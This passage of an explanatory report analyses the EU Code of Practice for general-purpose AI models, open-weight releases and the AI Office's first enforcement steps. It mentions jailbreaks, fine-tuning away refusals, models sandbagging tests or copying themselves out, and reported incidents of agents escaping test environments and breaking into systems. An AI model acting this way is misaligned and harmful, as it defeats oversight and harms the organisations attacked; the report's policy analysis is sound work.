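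The same four risks apply to open and closed models in the tier. But the Code lists a model's release strategy and the ease of removing its safeguards among the sources of risk, so a provider that plans to publish its weights has to consider what people could do with the model after removing its refusals. This makes it harder to justify openly releasing a model with extensive knowledge of weapons. That is a real burden on open developers, but it exists because nobody can recall published weights. The definition of loss of control could be misread as covering every open model, since no provider can shut down all the copies. Read in context, it concerns models that escape human control through their own behaviour, not ordinary downloads.

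The chairs also made some allowances for open models. In the third draft, for example, they dropped a requirement to monitor retired models, partly because it seemed hard to apply to open-weight models.

### The chairs' statement

In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter called it the best framework of its kind, but acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

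They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. They warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold would undermine this assumption, because hundreds of models might cross it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and consider criteria other than compute. They also wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for instance every two years, and an AI Office safety unit of 100 people.

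They also wanted the Commission to state that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". This bears on the dispute over rights because providers could then dismiss ordinary discrimination with more confidence. It would also help providers of older models. The Code requires signatories to assess the four specified risks for every model in the tier, but a provider whose model has fallen behind the frontier could argue that the model poses none of them in the legal sense.

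## What the Code of Practice asks of a systemic-risk model

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the Article 55 duties on model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security into ten commitments. They cover a general safety framework (Commitment 1), risk assessment (2 to 4), safeguards (5 and 6), a report on each model (7), and responsibility, incidents and records (8 to 10).

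Signatories to the Code gain legal certainty because they know in advance what the AI Office will look for, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. They do not gain the "presumption of conformity" that CSET also claims, because the Act reserves it for harmonised standards, and the final Code, like its drafts, does not count as conclusive evidence of compliance.

Suppose a company has trained a model called Linden with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold. Linden can read scientific papers, plan experiments and work out why a laboratory procedure failed. These abilities would be useful to vaccine developers, and might also be useful to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. The company could offer Linden through an API, which lets customers send requests to the company's own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

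### The framework

For either release, the company needs a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk in all its models. In it, the company states how much of each risk it accepts, which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions. The company must also forecast when one of its models will pass the highest level of danger any of them has reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions.

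The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Linden and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If notification and release are close together, the AI Office may have only about a week to read it before release.

The company must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. The review covers whether the company has followed its own rules, and if not, why.

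METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has published a sample framework for an imaginary developer (METR, 2025). It is based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. Companies can copy it freely, but METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code.

### Finding out how dangerous the model is

The company next identifies Linden's systemic risks, which must include the four that the Code specifies, one of which covers biological weapons. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A trained biologist using the API might get around Linden's refusals by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. If the weights were published, the same person could retrain Linden to stop refusing and connect it to other software, without the company seeing any of it.

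The company then tests the model and collects other evidence, such as scientific literature, past incidents and what rival models can do. Its tests must bring out the model's full abilities. The Code of Practice requires the testers to be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model in the scenarios, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. This is demanding if Linden is open, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it. To learn what it would be releasing, the company has to retrain Linden itself, removing its refusals and perhaps teaching it more biology.

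The testers need relevant expertise, enough computing power and access to the version of Linden with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods. One method is a human uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help and others without it. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model contributes.

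Finally, the company estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a figure or a rating such as "moderate". The third draft had required companies to use their best efforts to quantify the mandatory risks.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, the company must define risk tiers, which are levels of danger described by what a model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and there must be at least one that Linden has not reached. For biological weapons, the company might define them like this:

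1. The model helps no more than textbooks and a search engine would.
2. The model helps people with a biology degree complete laboratory steps at which they would otherwise fail.
3. The model enables people without training to produce a known pathogen.

Suppose Linden is in tier 2 once its refusals are gone. The company has to explain which safeguards make a tier 2 model acceptable. It also has to apply a safety margin, an allowance for error. If tier 3 begins where untrained volunteers succeed at half the tasks, for example, the company might act as though it began at a third. The margin has to account for the possibility that the tests underestimated Linden, that Linden will become more capable after the assessment, and that users will get around its safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

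If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company may not proceed. It has to add safeguards, restrict Linden or keep it off the market, and then repeat the assessment. The same rule applies to further development, so the company might have to stop work on Linden before anyone outside has used it.

Each signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable. No regulator sets a ceiling, and two signatories could accept different levels of the same risk. The second draft called for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" across all signatories, but the chairs removed this in the third draft because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways.

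A company may update its framework at any time, so CSET is only partly right that having to set limits in advance stops companies from adjusting them when a release decision is near. If the company raised its limit for biological risk a month before releasing Linden, it would have to record and justify the change and send the new version to the AI Office. The AI Office could then object that the company no longer met Article 55, but the Code would not have prevented the change. Even so, this is stricter than what companies did before. CSET cites assessments that found acceptable risk thresholds "almost universally undefined" among leading developers.

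### Outside evaluators

The Code partly restores the outside testing that negotiators dropped from the law in 2023. Both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must test each model before release. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for and must protect the company's secrets. They get the same kind of access, time and resources as the internal team, and the company may not store or analyse their test questions without permission.

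Industry bodies called the external assessments in the third draft "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Google had argued in 2023 that there were too few qualified testers. The final text lets a company go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The company must then take the extra uncertainty into account in its decision and explain to the AI Office what happened.

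The company chooses its own evaluators. They must not depend on it financially, but the Code does not specify how much income from one client would make them dependent. A small testing firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to Linden's strongest version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Companies can provide this access by publishing weights, so an open release meets part of the requirement.

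### Safeguards that must survive fine-tuning

Under the Code, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. Jailbreaking means tricking a model into answering a request it should refuse. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further on a small set of examples until it stops refusing. The company must also take its release strategy into account.

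With the API, the company can train Linden to refuse dangerous requests and run a separate filter on every question and answer. It can limit the most sensitive biology to vetted laboratories, close the accounts of users who try to get around the rules, and fix a weak filter within days.

With public weights, the company can rely only on protections that are hard to undo, such as leaving dangerous virology out of the training data. Adding that knowledge later would take more skill and data than removing a refusal. But the company would have to decide this before training, and the omission might make Linden less useful to vaccine developers.

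The company could also release Linden in stages, first through the API and later with open weights. Samwald and colleagues give this as an example of a safeguard. The delay would give others time to prepare defences, but it would be less useful for revealing the open version's dangers, because API users would have been using a filtered model.

If new tests put an open Linden in tier 3, the company could only remove the download page. The chairs recognised this in the third draft, where the duty to plan for taking a model off the market applied only "if not openly released". The final text lists withdrawal and recall among the possible measures "as necessary", but does not mention that they hardly work for published weights. An open release therefore needs a wider safety margin. The Code does not state this, but it follows from the requirement to account for users deactivating safeguards.

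Monitoring is also harder for an open model. The company can study how people use the API, but for an open model it has to search public forums, software repositories and known malware. Someone using Linden on a private computer to plan an attack would probably leave no trace in any of these.

### Security duties and published weights

Until release, the company must protect Linden's weights from theft. It must set a security goal that covers insiders and non-state attackers. Samwald and colleagues describe the non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The required measures include encryption, background checks, limits on who can reach the weights, and isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

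These security duties end when the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them. They do not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with downloadable weights, but they do apply to a model that only equals the best open model.

This exemption exists because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But the wording does not specify which capabilities count. If Linden were worse than an open rival at programming and conversation but better at biology, stealing it would still be dangerous. The AI Office should read the exemption to apply only if the open model is at least as capable in each area that matters for a systemic risk. This would fit the rule that signatories interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

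One open release can also change other companies' duties. If the company published Linden's weights, signatories with weaker models would no longer have to protect those models under the Code. The publisher need not have signed the Code or operate in Europe.

### The model report

The company must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report covers how the company built Linden, how it intends Linden to behave, the test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the risks with and without safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can check its interpretation of the results.

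Above all, the company has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which this justification would fail. For an open Linden, it might fail if somebody published a cheap way to restore the missing virology knowledge. The company would then have to update the report, though it could no longer do much about the released model.

The company sends the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The company does not need approval before release, so officials may find a gap in the report on an open Linden only after thousands of people have the weights.

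A company must send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one will replace it within a month. It must also complete a new assessment before releasing a changed version that could undermine its original justification.

### Responsibility, incidents and records

Commitment 8 covers who in the company is accountable for systemic risk. For example, a board committee oversees how the company handles systemic risk, and the heads of research or product manage the risks their work creates. A senior manager who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do this, and internal auditors check the whole arrangement. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

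The company should also promote a "healthy risk culture". One indicator in the Code is that the company does not retaliate against employees who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The third draft made non-retaliation a separate commitment. The chairs considered existing legal protection for whistleblowers inadequate and asked for a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

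Commitment 9 requires companies to report serious incidents involving their models. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
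| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects a connection to its model. The first report covers what happened, whom it harmed and what the company intends to do. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

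If someone used Linden to make a toxin and a person died, the company would have ten days from learning of Linden's role to report it. If the attacker had used the API, the company could check its logs as soon as the police asked, but if they had used an open model, it might learn of the connection from a newspaper months later, or never. The Code expects companies to follow media and police reports for this reason, but the deadline has little effect if nobody can tell which model the attacker used.

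Commitment 10 requires companies to keep detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this because it limits public scrutiny. The criticism applies particularly to open models, because people cannot learn from the weights what the developer's tests found.

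### Lighter duties for similar models and small firms

A company does not have to repeat everything for a model that is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. The older model, called a safe reference model, must meet these conditions:

- It was on the market before the publication of the Code in July 2025, or it has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has its report.
- The company knows enough about it to compare the two.
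- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if the company foresees no materially different scenarios, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and nothing known about its design, abilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard small increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. It compares the models separately for each risk.

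If Linden's successor qualified, the company would not have to use outside evaluators before release or give researchers free access afterwards. If it qualified for every risk, the company could also skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary. The company would still have to run its own tests on the model and write a report. If the reference model lost its status, for example after a serious incident, the company would have six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

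This relief avoids unnecessary work, but it has two weaknesses. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever having gone through the Code's assessment. And because a similarly safe model can itself become a reference, a company could release a series of models, each negligibly more capable than the last, until the final one is considerably more capable than the first. The rule against materially higher risk should prevent this, but only if the company or the AI Office compares the new model with the whole series.

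The company could not normally use the API version of Linden as a reference for an open version, even though their weights are identical, because the API version's safety depended partly on filters that the open version lacks.

Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, may include less detail in their model reports. They can make a single board member responsible for oversight and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring and outside evaluations. They still have to assess the same risks and meet the same incident deadlines, which is sensible because a dangerous model does as much harm when a small company releases it.

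### What the chairs changed after the third draft

The European Commission's third draft had 16 safety and security commitments. The final text has fewer, but the chairs merged many of them, so the lower number alone does not show that the Code became weaker. Some requirements did disappear or become optional.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | At least one that the provider calls unacceptable | At least one that the model has not reached |
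| Acceptance criteria | In line with best practice endorsed by international bodies or experts | Justified by the provider |
| Security | At least level SL3 on a scale from the research institute RAND | A goal set by the provider that covers non-state attackers and insiders |
| Release in stages | Best efforts, such as a closed release before an open one | An example of a safeguard |
| Early information for the AI Office | An assessment of the particular model within four weeks of notification | The general framework |
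| Outside evaluators | Assess systemic risks, including by testing the model | Test the model |
| Evaluation tools | Larger signatories share them with others | A recital on the advantages of sharing |
| Updated model reports | When the risks change materially | Also every six months for the most capable models |

A company still has to stop when it considers a risk unacceptable, so the change to the tiers matters less than it seems. But the company no longer has to name in advance a level of danger that it would never accept without adequate safeguards. The chairs gave the example of a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a state organisation, though only to illustrate the structure.

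Dropping SL3 also changed little in practice, because the chairs had described it as protection against well-resourced non-state attackers, and the final text requires much the same. Losing the early assessment mattered more. Under the draft, the company would have told the AI Office what it expected Linden to be able to do and how it planned to reduce the risks, possibly months before release. Officials could then have questioned an open release in time to influence it.

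In other respects the final text is stricter than the third draft. The chairs restored six-monthly reports, which that draft had dropped, for the most capable models. Companies must also protect a model's weights until they publish them, whereas the draft required protection only until they decided to publish.

Some lawmakers and an industry group criticized the Code. Lawmakers including Axel Voss wrote that it still narrowed the Act's scope. They also complained that most companies had reportedly seen the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, called the Code overly prescriptive, though he acknowledged that its safety measures were more streamlined than before.

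Both complaints have some basis. The Code is precise about procedures, such as deadlines, reports and who must approve what, but it largely leaves the most important questions to the company, such as how much risk is acceptable and how wide the safety margin should be. Companies therefore have to do a lot of paperwork, and lawmakers have no guarantee that it will lead to a particular level of safety.

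The Code's vague terms still impose some limits. Its glossary defines "appropriate" measures as those "suitable and necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and "state of the art" as going beyond accepted best practice, so a signatory cannot defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use the same one.

### Could a dangerous open model pass?

If the company followed its own framework, it could not publish the weights of Linden as described here. Linden is in tier 2 without its refusals, and the company relies on safeguards to make tier 2 acceptable, but users can remove those safeguards from an open model. The company would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from Linden, keep the weights private, or decide that an unprotected tier 2 model is acceptable.

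The Code does not rule out that last choice. The company might argue that Linden adds little because people with a biology degree already have many ways to get help, or because an open rival gives the same help. The Code's definition of the biological risk supports this reasoning. It refers to "significantly lowering the barriers" for malicious actors, and a second model that does what the first already does may not lower them much further. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every company uses it, the most permissive one sets the standard for all of them.

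The company could also make an honest mistake. If its testers failed to bring out Linden's full abilities, it might place Linden in tier 1 and conclude that the model needed no safeguards. Outside evaluators would make this less likely, but if the company looked for them and couldn't find any, it could release the weights anyway.

The AI Office can challenge any of these decisions, because the company still has to meet Article 55 whatever its framework permits. For open weights, the AI Office has to do so before release, when it has the company's notification and framework but may not yet have the test results. Officials would have to request those results, and they would need to know that the company planned to publish the weights.

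## Who signed the Code, and the first enforcement

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Aleph Alpha and Mistral also signed. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed that providers could use the Code to show compliance. According to the European Commission, the signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

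Meta was not on the list, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted only one of the Code's three chapters.

### Mistral, Meta and xAI

Mistral had argued in 2023 that the law should not regulate models. In early July 2025, it was one of more than 40 European companies that asked the Commission to postpone the rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems by two years. The Commission kept its date for the general-purpose model rules, and four weeks later Mistral was a signatory to the Code.

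Mistral's decision to sign was mostly consistent with the letter, which was an attempt to change the timetable. Once that failed, signing was the simplest way to comply with a law that Mensch had already called premature but workable. It was also less of a burden for Mistral than it would have been for Meta. The long chapter on safety and security applies only to companies with a model in the systemic-risk tier, and whether Mistral has one depends on training figures that it has not published. For its smaller models, the Code mostly covers documentation and copyright, which the Act regulates anyway.

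Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to TechInformed, it considered the Code too restrictive and said that it set Europe "down the wrong path". Joel Kaplan also complained that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta had practical reasons to refuse as well. Its licences do not qualify for the open-source exemption, and Llama 3.1 405B is presumed to be in the systemic-risk tier. A signatory that publishes the weights of such a model has to plan for users who remove its safeguards, so signing would have committed Meta to detailed procedures for the kind of release it was known for.

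xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and accused the Code of "overreach". A company that dislikes regulation might be expected to do the opposite, since that chapter contains the outside evaluators and the incident deadlines. One possible explanation is that it leaves the acceptable level of risk to each company, whereas the copyright chapter contains promises about training data that rightholders could later quote back. That is a guess, but it would fit the complaint.

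Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is good evidence that companies were not literally forced. They did face some pressure, though, since signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi.

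### Staying outside the Code

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it loses a convenient way of showing that it meets them. The European Commission applies this chapter by chapter, so xAI can use the Code for its safety duties but must find its own way to demonstrate compliance on documentation and copyright. Meta must do so for all its duties. Under Article 53 of the Act, the Commission assesses whether these alternatives are "adequate means of compliance".

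Meta can write its own risk framework and choose its own tests, but it has to persuade officials who will naturally compare them with the Code. It also cannot assume that the Code's four specified risks are the only ones that count. When enforcement began, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside those four among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

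TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was on the 2025 list of signatories. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had still not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

These companies publish many of the most widely used open-weight models, and the Act gives them little reason to sign the Code. If a model qualifies for the open-source exemption, its provider has few duties and needs no representative in the EU, so the AI Office may have no one in Europe to contact. Collecting a fine from a company without European business would also be hard. Alibaba, which owns the shopping site AliExpress, has more to lose than a laboratory that only uploads weights.

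### Dates and fines

The duties, the power to enforce them and the deadline for older models each have a different date. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, added or moved other dates.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models released from that day |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines |
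| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

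For the first year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce, and it could request documents but not require them. Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president in charge of technology, told a member of Parliament that providers would have to comply with requests for information and access to models from August 2026.

The 2027 date comes from Article 111(3), which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes as a special rule for models already on the market. This rule helps publishers of open weights the most. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 came out in 2024, so their developers have until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for these models. Anyone who wanted the weights will have downloaded them long before then. A closed provider usually retires its old models, and each replacement has to comply from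 release.

A provider that breaks the rules on general-purpose models risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and a start-up with €30 million could pay up to €15 million, half its annual turnover. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a small firm would probably pay much less than the maximum. Fines for banned uses of AI are higher, at up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

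Officials inspect a model by testing it, which requires the provider to give them access. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the detailed rules, in force since 10 August 2026. They cover the technical means of access, the choice of independent experts, and the provider's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings in writing.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

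The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its powers over model providers. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products. Legal 500 attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

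The regulation did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as an article on the legal site Mondaq stresses. Companies that had asked for a two-year pause therefore got much of it for uses of AI but none for models. This was nearly the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy had wanted in 2023. By the autumn of 2026 the Commission could fine a model's provider, but a firm selling a hiring tool built on that model had no high-risk duties for another year.

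That firm can still benefit from the rules on models. Unless the open-source exemption applies, the model's provider must already give the firm information about the model, and the firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 if the provider does not.

The regulation also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose developer built the underlying model, such as Mistral's own chatbot. If another company builds a chatbot on Mistral's open weights, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities normally supervise the chatbot. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to the National Law Review.

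### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026). Another Mondaq article gives 29 August, which cannot be right because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about the requests on 26 August. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

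The requests covered two subjects, one of which was safety and security. On that subject, the Commission wrote to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen described these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

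The copyright requests went to developers that had not published a training-data summary on the official template or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only cursory information or none at all.

The figure of more than 30 companies almost certainly covers both the safety and copyright groups, although Euractiv and Mondaq apply it to the copyright group alone. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission gave it as the total on 1 September. In October, Virkkunen spoke of about 10 companies asked about safety and about 20 asked about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

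The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code, so signing did not exempt them from requests. The Commission left out some providers with which it had already been in close contact, so a company that received no request has not necessarily passed a check.

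The legal basis is Article 91, which lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

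Accounts differ on what happens to a company that does not reply. According to Mondaq, ignoring a request can lead to a fine under Article 101. According to Euractiv, the Commission first sends a new request, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which fits Euractiv's version. Either way, the Commission would be unlikely to fine a company without a reminder.

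The questions about theft and about monitoring after release are mostly irrelevant to an open-weight model. The copyright questions apply in full, because the open-source exemption does not cover copyright duties. A developer that believed an open licence exempted it from all duties was therefore most likely to hear from the AI Office about copyright.

In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen said that the law obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts for testing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That duty appears only in the Code, not in Article 55. The Commission also sent companies guidance on how to conduct such evaluations, according to TVN24. If the Commission reads this part of the Code into Article 55, Meta will have gained little on this point by refusing to sign. Meta could challenge that reading in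 court and would have a reasonable case.

### Forty people

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Agence Europe had earlier reported 40 safety staff out of 140. All three safety figures are far below the 100 people that the Code's chairs asked for in 2025.

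Fortune (2026) reported that the office was expanding by 38 people, but according to Soares, the Commission has only proposed these posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the safety unit, it would have 76 people.

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime would not be credible unless the Commission imposed penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She thought it could start with cyber risks but should not neglect biological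 weapons or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

Touzet's advice is sensible for a unit of this size, but it would leave most open-weight providers with almost no supervision, including those whose efficient models fall just below the compute threshold. The Commission also had political reasons for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

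### After the first letters

The requests followed two widely reported failures. In mid-July an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

By November the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies, Virkkunen said in Lisbon. On Friday 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies had reported incidents, Virkkunen said, but the Commission lacked an overall picture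 and had learned of some cases from the press. She mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step.

The law may be weaker here than the questions suggest. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Hugging Face attack fell into a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The exemption would be a poor defence for a model already on the market, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. Even so, the AI Office may find it easier to enforce Article 55's risk-management requirements than to act on the attack itself.

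Critics wanted the EU to do more than ask questions. Axel Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November the think tank The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report, including their training compute.

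The Commission has not publicly named any open-weight provider as the target of a further step. Its November questions were about models that OpenAI and Anthropic were running themselves. The letter's point about compute matters more for open-weight models such as Mistral Large 4, whose classification depends on an unpublished token count. The AI Office has been able to demand that count since August 2026.
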